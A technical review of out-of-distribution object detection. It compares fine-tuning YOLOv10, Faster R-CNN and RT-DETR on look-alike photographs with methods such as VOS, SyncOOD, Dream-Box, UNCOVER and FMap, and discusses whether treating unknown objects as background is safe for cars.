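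The rule's effect on known-class images gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. If the rule also removed 56% of the BDD100K detector's hallucinations on Near-OoD, they would fall from 2,576 to about 1,140 without any training. Fine-tuning would then account for the fall from 1,140 to 394, a 65% reduction instead of 85%.

If the original PASCAL-VOC detector didn't use the rule, the same calculation would remove 51% of its 2,150 hallucinations and leave about 1,045. That is fewer than the 1,201 that remain after fine-tuning, so training on look-alikes would have made the detector worse, which is unlikely. The original detector therefore probably used the rule already. The other possibility is that the rule removes a smaller share of hallucinations on look-alikes than of false detections on known-class images, where many errors may be low-scoring extra boxes around real objects.

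The original model and test images are public, so anyone could check this by running the model on Near-OoD at a threshold of 0.25, with and without the rule. Only one of the two counts should be close to 2,576.

### Results for RT-DETR

Like YOLOv10, RT-DETR has no separate background output, so its class scores must be low wherever there is no known object. Wu and colleagues therefore reuse the YOLO procedure without adding a rule.

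| Known classes | Test set | Original | Original + KNN | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Near-OoD | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| BDD100K | Far-OoD | 1,220 | 708 | 426 | 240 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Near-OoD | 2,311 | 1,643 | 964 | 386 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Far-OoD | 1,589 | 1,001 | 966 | 470 |

Fine-tuning removes 69% of the BDD100K detector's hallucinations on Near-OoD and 65% on Far-OoD. For PASCAL-VOC, the reductions are 58% and 39%. On Far-OoD, fine-tuning is barely better than the filter alone, leaving 966 hallucinations compared with 1,001.

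With RT-DETR, the filter is more effective after fine-tuning. On PASCAL-VOC with Near-OoD, it accepts 71% of the original detector's hallucinations and 40% of the fine-tuned detector's. With YOLOv10 on BDD100K, the acceptance rate rose after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have moved RT-DETR's features for unknown objects further from those for known objects. The filter threshold may also have changed. The counts for the fine-tuned YOLOv10 use a threshold set after removing atypical known objects, and the paper does not specify which threshold it uses for RT-DETR.

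The main weakness of this experiment is that Wu and colleagues report no mAP for the fine-tuned RT-DETR, so it is unclear how much accuracy on real cars and pedestrians, if any, was lost in the reduction from 3,145 to 967. M-Hood provides no RT-DETR models either, so checking would mean repeating the training.

### The same results for two detectors

Wu and colleagues also compare seven filters on each fine-tuned detector. The BDD100K results for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR are identical to four decimal places for all seven filters on both test sets. Two detectors that make different numbers of mistakes would not produce fourteen identical values, so at least one of the results tables probably contains a copying error.

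The detection counts show which detector the values belong to, because FPR95 multiplied by the number of hallucinations should give a whole number of boxes, apart from rounding. Both tables list 0.5429 for the KNN filter on Near-OoD. RT-DETR makes 967 detections there, and 0.5429 × 967 is 525, the published count after filtering. Faster R-CNN makes 394 detections, and 0.5429 × 394 is 213.9, which is neither a whole number nor the published 207. All fourteen values pass this test for RT-DETR, so the Faster R-CNN table almost certainly contains the copied rows.

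The error doesn't affect the hallucination counts, but it weakens the claim that KNN is consistently the best filter for Faster R-CNN. Only the two PASCAL-VOC rows remain as evidence. KNN is best on Far-OoD, with an FPR95 of 42.45%. Mahalanobis is better than KNN on Near-OoD, with 49.96% compared with 59.12%, so it would leave 600 hallucinations instead of 710. For RT-DETR, KNN is best in three of the four comparisons, and BAM is slightly better in the fourth.

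### Comparing the three detectors

The table shows how much fine-tuning alone reduces hallucinations, with the number of remaining hallucinations in brackets. The YOLOv10 figures come from the extended version of the study.

| Known classes and test set | YOLOv10 | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, Near-OoD | 81.0% (133) | 84.7% (394) | 69.3% (967) |
| BDD100K, Far-OoD | 87.2% (85) | 85.2% (242) | 65.1% (426) |
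| PASCAL-VOC, Near-OoD | 65.5% (326) | 44.1% (1,201) | 58.3% (964) |
| PASCAL-VOC, Far-OoD | 70.2% (131) | 55.4% (596) | 39.2% (966) |

Fine-tuning reduces hallucinations in all twelve cases, so the effect is not limited to YOLOv10. Faster R-CNN's percentage reduction is about the same as YOLOv10's on BDD100K but much smaller on PASCAL-VOC. YOLOv10 has the fewest remaining hallucinations in every comparison. On BDD100K with Near-OoD, the fine-tuned RT-DETR still produces 967 hallucinations, more than the 701 YOLOv10 produced before fine-tuning.

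YOLOv10 isn't necessarily the safest design, because a confidence of 0.25 means something different in each detector. YOLOv10's training targets depend on overlap, so if the best available box overlaps a car by 0.6, its target score is 0.6. The second stage of Faster R-CNN instead uses a target of 1 for "car" for any proposal that overlaps the car by at least 0.5. Its class scores must also sum to 1, while YOLOv10 and RT-DETR score each class independently.

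Wu and colleagues use YOLO's default confidence threshold of 0.25 for all three detectors, which appears loose for Faster R-CNN. If the precision figures above use the same threshold, then without the background rule, nearly four in ten of its detections on ordinary driving images are wrong. YOLOv10 may report fewer unknown objects at 0.25 partly because it also reports fewer known ones.

The percentages also depend on the threshold, since a general drop in scores could cause part of each reduction. Comparing the detectors at equal recall, as suggested for YOLOv10, would avoid this problem and put all three on the same scale.

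Faster R-CNN was also trained differently from the other detectors, with frozen layers and a tenfold weight on look-alikes, so its results reflect those choices as well as its two-stage design. Fine-tuning it with all layers trainable would help separate the effects of training and design.

### Why does PASCAL-VOC improve less?

In all three detectors, fine-tuning helps less on PASCAL-VOC than on BDD100K, for both test sets. Since the detectors differ in design, the cause is probably in the data. Wu and colleagues do not test any explanation, so those that follow are conjecture.

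The BDD100K detectors may simply have learned to report fewer objects in everyday photographs, as suggested for YOLOv10. If so, their advantage should shrink on *Drive-SynOOD-OD*, where the unknown objects appear in driving scenes.

Unknown animals may also be harder to reject because they resemble the animal classes in PASCAL-VOC. This would explain why YOLOv10 and Faster R-CNN improve less on Near-OoD than on Far-OoD. However, RT-DETR improves more on Near-OoD, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

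Another possibility is that the driving detectors' errors fall into fewer classes. On photographs of horses, most of the BDD100K detector's hallucinations were false pedestrians, so lowering one class score removed many errors. PASCAL-VOC errors may be spread over more classes, each of which needs its own look-alikes. This should be less of a problem in Faster R-CNN, because its background output lowers all class scores together, but Faster R-CNN has the largest gap between the two datasets on both test sets.

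Its frozen layers could explain that. If the backbone gives a known dog and an unknown fox nearly the same features, the later layers cannot lower the fox's score without also lowering the dog's. The driving detector has no animal classes, so this conflict arises less often. Repeating the PASCAL-VOC experiment with a trainable backbone, and measuring how many real dogs the detector still finds, would test this explanation.

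## Which training objects work best?

Wu and colleagues train on look-alikes because they expect the detector to learn most from objects similar to the known classes. They tested this on the YOLOv10 driving detector by changing the categories of the training photographs. To measure resemblance, they used CLIP, which maps images and words to vectors. They compared the vectors of candidate categories with those of the known classes, once using category names and once using representative photographs. For each known class, they took either the three closest categories or the three most distant ones. They fine-tuned the detector on 500 photographs from those categories and 2,000 driving images.

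| Source of the 500 photographs | Detections on Near-OoD | Detections on Far-OoD | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 770 | 574 | 26.28 |
| Categories proposed by the language model | 219 | 93 | 25.06 |
| Closest by name | 143 | 60 | 24.57 |
| Most distant by name | 226 | 108 | 25.23 |
| Closest by appearance | 233 | 89 | 25.04 |
| Most distant by appearance | 239 | 132 | 25.30 |

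Training on even the most distant categories removes about 70% of the hallucinations on Near-OoD and about 80% on Far-OoD. Choosing the closest categories by name removes a further 11% of the original number on Near-OoD and 8% on Far-OoD. Choosing them by appearance helps about as much on Far-OoD, but on Near-OoD the closest and most distant categories differ by only six boxes, which could easily be chance.

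Choosing training objects with similar names works better than choosing ones with similar appearance, which is odd because the detector only processes pixels. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the Near-OoD test images partly by meaning, so categories with similar names may also be more like those images.

Training on the categories closest by name also reduces accuracy the most. mAP falls by 1.71 points, compared with 1.05 for the most distant categories. For partly hidden objects, mAP falls from 6.61 to 6.22, while every other version stays at 6.49 or above. Part of the extra reduction in false detections may therefore come from lower confidence scores for all objects, and only a comparison at equal recall would show how much.

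The "most distant" categories may not be very distant, either. Wu and colleagues do not specify which list of categories they ranked. If they ranked all of Caltech 256, the most distant categories could be almost anything. If they ranked the list that the language model had already proposed, even the most distant ones resemble a known class to some degree.

Like the main experiment, this one has no control run that fine-tunes on the driving images alone or on those images plus ordinary background photographs. The first control would matter more here because the original detector made the most errors on these 2,000 driving images, and more training on them might remove some hallucinations without any look-alikes. If fine-tuning with 500 random background photographs left about 240 hallucinations on Near-OoD, the choice of categories would hardly matter, and there would be no need for a language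 model to propose them. If it left 600, even loosely related objects would be much more useful than plain background.

The original detector's counts in this table differ from the 701 and 666 in the main results, so the counts here are comparable only with each other. The totals are close, at 1,344 here and 1,367 in the main results, so the two experiments may have divided similar images differently between Near-OoD and Far-OoD.

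### Fewer driving images and a different photo collection

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the method needs the whole driving dataset and whether it depends on Caltech 256. For the second test, they took the same categories from Objects365 instead, a large dataset made for training detectors.

| Driving images | Look-alikes from | Detections on Near-OoD | Detections on Far-OoD | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
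| All | Caltech 256 | 133 | 85 | 25.56 |
| 2,000 with the most errors | Caltech 256 | 170 | 63 | 24.92 |
| 2,000 with the most errors | Objects365 | 118 | 55 | 24.28 |

With only 2,000 driving images, total hallucinations rise slightly, from 218 to 233, and mAP falls by another 0.64 points. If the number of look-alikes stays at about 2,000, each epoch has about 4,000 images instead of 72,000, so training is roughly 18 times faster. That is a reasonable trade for someone who needs to correct a detector quickly. The smaller driving set also makes look-alikes half of the training data instead of 3%, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

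The method works with both photo collections, and the researchers conclude that it is robust to the choice between them. However, switching from Caltech to Objects365 removes another 52 hallucinations on Near-OoD, far more than choosing categories by appearance did. Caltech photographs typically show one main object, while collections made for detectors tend to show whole scenes, so each Objects365 image may contain more objects that the detector has to learn to ignore. Such scenes are also more likely to include a person or car that the automatic check missed, which would fit the further drop in mAP.

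Across the two tables, most of the benefit appears to come from the first 500 photographs. With the language model's categories and the 2,000 driving images, 500 photographs left 219 and 93 hallucinations, while the larger set, presumably about 2,000 photographs, left 170 and 63.

### VOS: outliers without images

Other researchers create artificial training outliers. VOS, by Du and colleagues, generates feature vectors instead of images and uses them while training Faster R-CNN.

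1. It keeps 1,000 recent feature vectors for each known class, taken from the last layer before the class scores.
2. It computes the average μ_k of each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes.
3. For each class, it draws 10,000 random vectors from a multivariate bell curve with this average and covariance.
4. It keeps the vector v with the lowest likelihood,

p(v) = exp(−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)) / ((2π)^(m/2) |Σ|^(1/2)),

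where m is the number of features.

5. It computes class scores and an energy for v, and trains a small network to distinguish the energies of such outliers from those of known objects.

The training loss is

L = L_class + L_box + β · L_outlier,

where L_outlier is the small network's error and β its weight. The small network then serves as the filter. The outlier term changes the detector's weights too, but nothing in it discourages the detector from drawing a box around an unknown object.

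The exponent in step 4 contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the least likely vector is the one furthest from the class average. With 1,024 features, a common size for this layer, the furthest of 10,000 random vectors lies at a distance of about 35, only slightly further than the typical distance of about 32. This fits the aim of placing outliers just outside the known classes.

Du and colleagues compared VOS with other sources of outliers on PASCAL-VOC, using MS-COCO images as the unknowns. Each filter except the one in the first row was trained on the outliers listed.

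| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy filter) | 83.69% |
| Blends of two known objects | 61.23–63.99% |
| Random background proposals | 66.03% |
| Proposals with a high background score | 77.26% |
| Images from a generative network | 83.67% |
| Random noise vectors | 85.98% |
| VOS | 88.70% |
| Photographs from OpenImages | 90.18% |

The YOLOv10 experiment had no control trained on random backgrounds. The closest substitute in these studies is the background proposals, which made the filter worse than using no outliers. Du and colleagues attribute this to the proposals being close to the known data. A proposal can count as background and still contain a third of a car, so a filter that learns to reject it may also reject cars. Photographs of empty fields would not have this problem. Du and colleagues also trained a filter, not a detector that ignores objects, so their result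 doesn't show how random backgrounds would affect YOLOv10.

Real photographs gave the best result, but their 1.5-point lead is small given that the AUROC of VOS had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs. Training on the photographs also used a different loss, that of outlier exposure. Random noise achieved nearly half of VOS's improvement over the energy filter, so even crude outliers help. With PLUM, which uses no outliers, Lee and colleagues later obtained a higher AUROC than VOS in all four pairings.

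### Replacing the bell curves

VOS assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud in feature space. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, avoid this assumption with a *normalising flow*. This is a neural network f that converts feature vectors into points that follow a standard bell curve, and can also run in reverse. Because the conversion is reversible, the likelihood of any feature vector v follows from

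log p(v) = log N(f(v); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂v|,

where N is the standard bell curve and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around v. The method draws random points from the bell curve, converts them back into feature vectors, and uses those with a likelihood below a threshold as outliers. As in VOS, a small classifier learns to separate the energies of known objects and outliers while Faster R-CNN trains.

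A flow can model a class whose data form two separate clusters and place outliers in the gap between them. The gain over VOS is modest. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, the flow has an FPR95 of 44.15% and an AUROC of 89.71%, compared with 47.77% and 89.00% for VOS.

### Painting unknown objects into photographs

Image generators let people see whether a synthetic unknown object is plausible, which they can't judge by looking at a feature vector. These generators can also *inpaint*, or replace one region of a photograph and leave the rest unchanged.

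*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents SyncOOD, which uses inpainting to train a filter. The language model GPT-4 generates a list of unknown objects that could replace each known class, such as a mannequin, a scarecrow or a puppet for "person". The image generator Stable Diffusion then paints one of them over a labelled person in a training photograph, and a segmentation model, SAM, finds the new object's exact outline so that the box fits. The method discards the example if the new box overlaps the old one too little.

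SyncOOD also checks resemblance from the detector's point of view. It keeps a new object only if the cosine similarity between its features and those of the object it replaced lies between two limits,

ε_low < sim(z_new, z_old) < ε_up.

The lower limit removes objects that the detector would not confuse with the original, and the upper limit removes those that are practically the same as it. This is a more direct test than comparing category names, because it measures what this detector responds to. Wu and colleagues could apply the same test to their photographs.

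The detector, a Faster R-CNN, stays frozen, so its mAP doesn't change. Only a three-layer network learns from the new objects. Like SAFE, it uses features from several layers of the detector. Liu and colleagues removed any suggested object that resembled a category in the test images, then tested the method on the standard benchmark. They report a lower FPR95 than earlier methods and found that accurate boxes and a matching background were both crucial. The matching background also prevents the network from learning to tell photo collections apart, since the known and unknown training objects appear in the same scenes.

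Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025), in *Dream-Box*, also paint over objects in PASCAL-VOC photographs, but they ask for strange versions of the known classes instead of other objects. One version of their method uses 20 written prompts, such as a request for a transparent dog that seems both solid and liquid. The other adds random noise to the vector that represents the class name:

prompt vector = CLIP(class name) + σ · noise.

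With σ of 1 or less, most images look like ordinary members of the class. With σ = 5, the images break up and show no recognisable object. A value of 2.5 worked best, but even then a bus was still recognisable, a bottle was not, and a dog disappeared.

Isaac-Medina and Breckon trained a Faster R-CNN and a small network that separates known objects from outliers by their energy, using the original photographs and 5,000 altered ones. They trained the region proposal network to treat the outliers as objects, while Wu and colleagues do the opposite. The table gives their results on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, and the figures they list for the plain energy filter.

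| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy filter, no outliers | 56.89% | 83.69% | 48.7 |
| Dream-Box, written prompts | 59.37% | 80.43% | 48.2 |
| Dream-Box, noise added to class names | 65.03% | 79.27% | 49.5 |

Both versions of Dream-Box do worse than a filter that needs no outliers, and much worse than VOS. Isaac-Medina and Breckon quote figures for VOS with a different backbone, but its FPR95 is almost the same with Dream-Box's backbone, at 47.53%. The proposal network may be part of the reason. If it passes on more unknown objects, the filter has to classify more boxes, and perhaps harder ones, which can raise FPR95 even if the filter itself is no worse. Another likely cause is that erasing the dogs leaves patches of empty grass labelled as unknown objects.

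Isaac-Medina and Breckon think the written prompts worked better because their outliers stay closer to real objects. This is only weak evidence that resemblance helps, since the two versions also differ in other ways and neither improves on the plain filter.

### Training a detector to report unknown objects

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* trains the whole detector on inpainted images, with an extra class for unknown objects. ChatGPT supplied 90 categories of objects that would be unusual in a street, such as alligators and vacuum cleaners. Stable Diffusion then painted objects from these categories over known objects or onto empty road in images from NuImages, a driving-scene dataset. This gave 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 artificial unknown ones.

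The researchers tested the detectors on photographs of real obstacles and animals on roads. They measured average precision for the unknown class, averaged over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must fit the object. The best of their three detectors scored 57.6 out of 100 on RoadObstacle, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly and 39.2 on Fishyscapes. The strongest earlier method, which searches for unknown objects with text prompts, scored 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 on the same three sets.

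They also retrained VOS on NuImages. VOS found only 2.9% of the objects in RoadObstacle, compared with 85.2% for their method on DINO-DETR, one of their transformer detectors. VOS can only assess boxes that its detector outputs, and its detector output very few. But their method also made 471 false detections, compared with 17 for VOS.

Further tests with DINO-DETR show which properties of the training objects matter. The AP values are for RoadObstacle unless the table names another test set.

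| Change to the artificial objects | AP before | AP after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 20 categories that also occur in the tests | 48.7 | 47.2 |
| Remove 20 other categories | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Keep only a quarter of the objects | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| Use the original boxes instead of fitted ones | 46.9 | 1.3 |
| Leave the 20 test categories unlabelled (RoadAnomaly) | 26.0 | 20.0 |

The exact categories and the number of objects make little difference, which agrees with the small effect of resemblance in the YOLOv10 experiment. Box quality matters far more, because the detector has to learn where an unknown object begins and ends. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by using photographs labelled as background, which need no boxes.

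The last row is especially relevant to their method because an unlabelled object in a training image counts as background. On RoadAnomaly, AP was 25.8 when the researchers removed the 20 categories and 20.0 when they left the objects in place without labels. This is independent evidence that background labels make a detector respond less to an object. It does not show that the effect spreads to other kinds of object, because these categories also occur in the test images.

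The extra class reduces overall accuracy on known objects only slightly. For DINO-DETR, mAP falls from 40.8 to 38.8, but AP falls by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers. Both are rare in the training data, and painting over one removes a training example. Buses are also rare, but the researchers painted over none of them, and their AP falls by only 0.7 points. Adding photographs to the training data does not remove any known objects.

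An extra class worked less well for Du and colleagues. When they assigned VOS's artificial vectors to one, FPR95 on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO rose from 47.53% to 65.25%. The vectors affect only how the detector classifies a box, while inpainted objects also train it to find the object, which may explain the difference.

### Rendered objects for a drone

Of these researchers, only Blei, Jourdan and Gählert (2022) train a YOLO detector on artificial objects, in *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection*. They work on drones that must avoid other aircraft. A drone has to steer around an oddly shaped hot-air balloon even if its detector cannot classify it, so the detector should report unknown objects with medium confidence instead of ignoring them. Two thresholds divide the confidence scores into background (low), unknown (medium) and known (high).

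They added 692 computer-generated images of five 3D models to a set of aerial photographs with 12,247 known objects, and trained YOLOX with an extra term called the *margin entropy loss*. The entropy

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probabilities are even. The loss is

L_me = max(m + H_known − H_unknown, 0),

where H_known and H_unknown are the average entropies for known and unknown objects and m is the desired gap. Suppose m is 0.4 and known objects have an average entropy of 0.2. If unknown objects average 0.45, the loss is 0.15, and it reaches zero when they average 0.6. Training then stops pushing, which should limit the damage to known objects.

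The method raised Separability, the paper's own measure, by 129% to about 0.49 out of 1 on 332 renderings of three other 3D models. Separability combines how well the detector distinguishes unknown objects from background and from known objects. mAP rose from 37.5 to 41.6. Blei and colleagues rejected FPR95 because a detector considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them background, which keeps the false positive rate close to zero. This problem affects a rate calculated over all candidates, but not the standard benchmark's FPR95, which uses only reported detections.

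The main weakness is that the unknown objects were renderings in both training and testing. The detector may have learned to recognise computer graphics instead of unfamiliar objects, and only a test with real balloons could rule this out.

### Generated images or real photographs?

Artificial feature vectors take the least effort to prepare, because they need no images. Photographs take little preparation in Wu and colleagues' method, which uses a few hundred to 2,000 from an existing collection and a model to remove those with known objects. It doesn't need bounding boxes. Preparation work is nevertheless the usual objection to photographs, and *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives it as a reason for Dream-OOD, which generates whole outlier images for training classifiers. Inpainting needs a run of the image generator for every object, and then another model to check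 the result.

That check is essential because the generator often fails to follow the prompt. In the street-scene study, the researchers tried to replace 9,952 cars, and in 1,307 cases (13%) the generator produced another car. Without a correction, the detector would have learned to label these cars as unknown. Restoring them raised AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7. SyncOOD's overlap test would not catch such a car, since it fills the same box, though the upper limit on similarity might. Photographs also contain stray known objects, but these are usually incidental, whereas in inpainting the mistake is the labeled object itself.

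Generated objects can also have blurred edges or unnatural lighting, and a network could learn to detect these flaws instead of the object. This can't fully explain the results of the street-scene study, because the detectors also found real obstacles. Photographs don't have these generation flaws, but a driving detector could learn to ignore everyday photographs in general, a shortcut that wouldn't work for an alligator inpainted on a real street.

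The published results can't show which source is better. VOS, the normalising flow and Dream-Box share a test, so their FPR95 values are roughly comparable. The street-scene study measures how many unknown objects a detector finds and labels as unknown, Blei and colleagues use their own measure, and Wu and colleagues count the false boxes that remain. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a detector that ignored every unknown object would leave no false boxes for Wu and colleagues to count, but would have an AP of zero in the street-scene study.

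A fairly simple way to compare them directly would be to fine-tune one copy of a YOLOv10 driving detector on 500 photographs of animals and another on 500 driving scenes with the same kinds of animal painted in, labelling the animals as background in both sets. Counting each copy's false pedestrian detections on photographs of real animals on roads, at equal recall for real pedestrians, would show whether a matching background is worth the extra work and labelling errors.

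## Is it safe to treat unknown objects as background?

After look-alike training, the driving detector ideally returns no box for the horse on the road. The planning software then no longer receives a false "pedestrian", but it also gets no warning that something large is in the lane. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* raises this objection with a similar example, in which a car trained on city streets meets a wild animal on a country road and treats it as background.

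In Wu and colleagues' counts on Near-OoD, the KNN filter rejects 338 of the original BDD100K detector's boxes, which a system could pass on as warnings of an unknown object. After the training, the filter rejects only 53 boxes, so most of the possible warnings disappear along with the false labels. Some of the missing boxes probably lay on bare background or duplicated another box, so fewer objects than boxes were lost.

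### What each error costs

The consequences of an error depend on what the detector is used for. The same detector could run in a car or in a camera that counts pedestrians on a bridge for city planners.

| Output for a horse | Pedestrian counter | Car |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | The count is one too high | The car probably brakes, but may predict the horse's movements badly |
| No box | The count is right | The car may hit the horse |
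| "Unknown object" | The count is right, but someone may have to check the image | The car can brake or steer around it |

Treating the horse as background is right for the counter, but it may be the worst of the three for the car. *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that overlooking a dangerous unknown object can be worse than mislabelling it, because a car that mistakes the object for another road user may still plan much the same manoeuvre as if it had identified the object correctly.

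Detecting a pedestrian in a shadow or a road marking is different, because the car may brake unnecessarily and another car may hit it from behind. Schmarje and colleagues consider false detections potentially as dangerous as missed objects, for example in emergency braking systems. Whether removing a hallucination helps therefore depends on what was in the box, which a count of hallucinations does not show.

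A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of removed boxes that lay on a real obstacle in the car's path, B the cost of a needless stop and M the cost of overlooking an obstacle. If the car would have braked correctly for every falsely labelled obstacle, removing the boxes helps overall when

(1 − q)B > qM, or q < B / (B + M).

If missing an obstacle is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, removing boxes does more good than harm only if fewer than 2% of them lie on obstacles. The factor of 50 is only an illustration, but any large factor would make the acceptable share small for a car that relies on this detector alone.

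### Detectors that report unknown objects

*Open-set* detectors label known objects with their class and other objects as "unknown", which is enough for a car to avoid a horse it wasn't trained to recognise. *Open-world* detectors also learn new classes after people label some of the unknown objects. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) traces the term "open world object detection" to a 2021 paper by Joseph and colleagues.

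Training such a detector requires examples of unknown objects, and the original training images already contain many. PASCAL-VOC annotators drew boxes around only 20 classes, so ordinary training treats other objects, such as lamps, as background. UNKAD, the method in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, labels these objects automatically while training Faster R-CNN.

1. The region proposal network learns to find the labelled objects.
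2. The method takes the objectness scores of proposals that match labelled objects and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. It labels a proposal "unknown" if its score exceeds μ + σ and its overlap with every labelled object is at most 0.3.
4. The second stage learns "unknown" as an additional class, and both stages then train once more.

UNKAD found 5.19% of the unknown objects in the test, and 2.83% of its "unknown" reports were correct. A standard Faster R-CNN with an MSP filter found 2.46%, and 4.20% of its reports were correct. UNKAD did not reduce mAP on known classes. Its true precision may be higher, because a correct box on an object that nobody labelled counts as an error. But a recall of 5% is far too low for use in a car.

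According to the same paper, a detector that treats every unknown object as background gets a perfect score on the simplified Wilderness Impact, as it does on a raw hallucination count.

*Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (2022) takes its examples from video. It selects objects with moderate energy scores from other frames and measures how much their features differ from those of an object in the current frame. It uses the resulting examples to train a filter, as VOS does, so it still depends on the detector to draw a box first.

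UNCOVER doesn't need new labels either, because it reuses labels from other photo collections. Schmarje and colleagues train YOLOX on driving scenes with eight known classes. They add images from MS-COCO or LVIS, a collection with many more classes, and label every object outside the eight classes "unknown". They combine two driving images with two from the other collection in each training mosaic, then blend the mosaic with another driving scene to reduce the difference in style.

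The detector also learns an *occupancy* score, which estimates how much of a predicted box b contains labelled objects of any class. If g₁, …, g_n are the true boxes, the training target is

occupancy = area of b covered by g₁, …, g_n / area of b.

For example, a badly placed box of 10,000 pixels might cover half of each of two cars whose true boxes have 8,000 pixels each and do not overlap. Its occupancy is then 8,000/10,000, or 0.8, but its intersection over union with either car is only 4,000/14,000, or 0.29. Detectors often place boxes on unknown objects badly, so filtering by a score that rewards accurate placement tends to remove these boxes. UNCOVER keeps a box with a low ordinary score if its occupancy is high enough, and reports it as "unknown".

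The table shows the share of unknown objects that each detector found. Schmarje and colleagues prompted the open-vocabulary detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, with names such as "animal", "pallet" and "shopping cart".

| Test set, with examples of its unknown objects | UNCOVER, trained on Cityscapes | UNCOVER, trained on BDD100K | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (bins, bags, trailers) | 15.7% | 17.9% | 12.2% | 30.5% |
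| BDD100K (traffic lights and signs) | 39.4% | 84.4% | 29.2% | 78.4% |
| Fishyscapes (lost cargo) | 58.6% | 55.8% | 33.7% | 74.0% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies (a giraffe) | 93.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles (a ball) | 77.8% | 88.9% | 62.2% | 93.3% |
| Images per second | 26 | 26 | 31 | 6 |

UNCOVER runs far faster than Grounding DINO and barely lowers accuracy on known classes, with mAP on Cityscapes falling from 36.03 to 35.91. A detector can therefore learn to report unknown objects without losing many known ones.

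The recall figures are less impressive than they look. They allow up to 100 "unknown" boxes per image, far more than a car could brake for. The detector with the highest BDD100K figure had already learned to call traffic lights and street signs "unknown", because LVIS contains them, so that figure does not measure recall on unfamiliar kinds of object. The two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets are also tiny. All their published percentages are multiples of 1/16 and 1/45, which suggests 16 anomalies and 45 obstacles. UNCOVER misses more than four out of five unknown objects on Cityscapes, where many are small or partly hidden.

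Schmarje and colleagues also tested a version that drops the "unknown" class and relies on occupancy alone. On Fishyscapes, recall fell from 58.6% to 48.1%, which they call a severe drop, but false alarms on the road surface fell by 94%. An emergency braking system might work better with this version.

### How much can an ordinary YOLO detector find?

In *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data*, Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) test whether a one-stage detector can report unknown objects without retraining. The study appeared in *Neural Networks* in July 2026. Their filter, FMap, avoids the problem that YOLO's grids produce features that can't be compared with each other.

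1. FMap takes the features inside each correctly predicted box in the training images and sorts them by class and by the grid that produced the box.
2. It groups each set of features into one or more clusters and stores their averages.
3. It scores a new box by its distance to the nearest average for the same class and grid.
4. It sets a separate threshold for each class and grid that keeps 95% of correct detections, and labels boxes beyond the threshold "unknown".

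An optional step first uses a small network to compress the features to 32 numbers.

The preprint reports results for YOLOv8 trained on PASCAL-VOC. The test images come from *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023), a benchmark with labelled unknown objects. One set of 504 images contains only unknown objects, and another set of 897 images contains 2,533 known and 2,658 unknown objects. The table shows how lowering the detector's confidence threshold affects a simple version of FMap.

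| Confidence threshold | mAP on PASCAL-VOC | Unknown objects found | "Unknown" reports that are correct | Unknown objects given a known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66.2 | 12.7% | 57.8% | 368 |
| 0.01 | 63.7 | 19.7% | 44.0% | 483 |
| 0.005 | 62.9 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 536 |

The third and fourth columns refer to the images with only unknown objects, and the last column to the mixed images. A lower threshold nearly doubles the share of unknown objects found but also produces more false labels. Accuracy on known classes also falls. Even in the first row, it is well below the 75.0 of the detector without a filter, because FMap marks some known objects as unknown.

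Martinez-Seras and colleagues add a search of the finest grid to find objects that the detector did not report. The search combines all the grid's features into one map of activity, draws boxes around the active regions and keeps the most promising ones. At a confidence threshold of 0.05, it raises recall from 12.7% to 27.0% but lowers precision from 57.8% to 23.9%. The number of false labels stays at 368 because the search only adds boxes.

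The rule for choosing those boxes may favour unknown objects that resemble a known class. It divides each box's distances to the known classes by their sum, computes the entropy of the result and keeps the boxes with low entropy. With four classes, distances of 1, 5, 5 and 5 give an entropy of 0.91, while four equal distances give the maximum of 1. An unknown object equally far from every class therefore ranks last.

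Martinez-Seras and colleagues also combine FMap with MSP, which they compute from YOLO's raw scores. The combined system can mark a box as unknown if either filter does, or only if both do.

| Filter | Confidence threshold | mAP on PASCAL-VOC | Unknown objects found | "Unknown" reports that are correct | Unknown objects given a known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.05 | 71.9 | 29.8% | 56.5% | 123 |
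| Either MSP or FMap | 0.05 | 56.7 | 30.7% | 56.3% | 79 |
| Both MSP and FMap | 0.01 | 76.5 | 32.0% | 41.7% | 262 |

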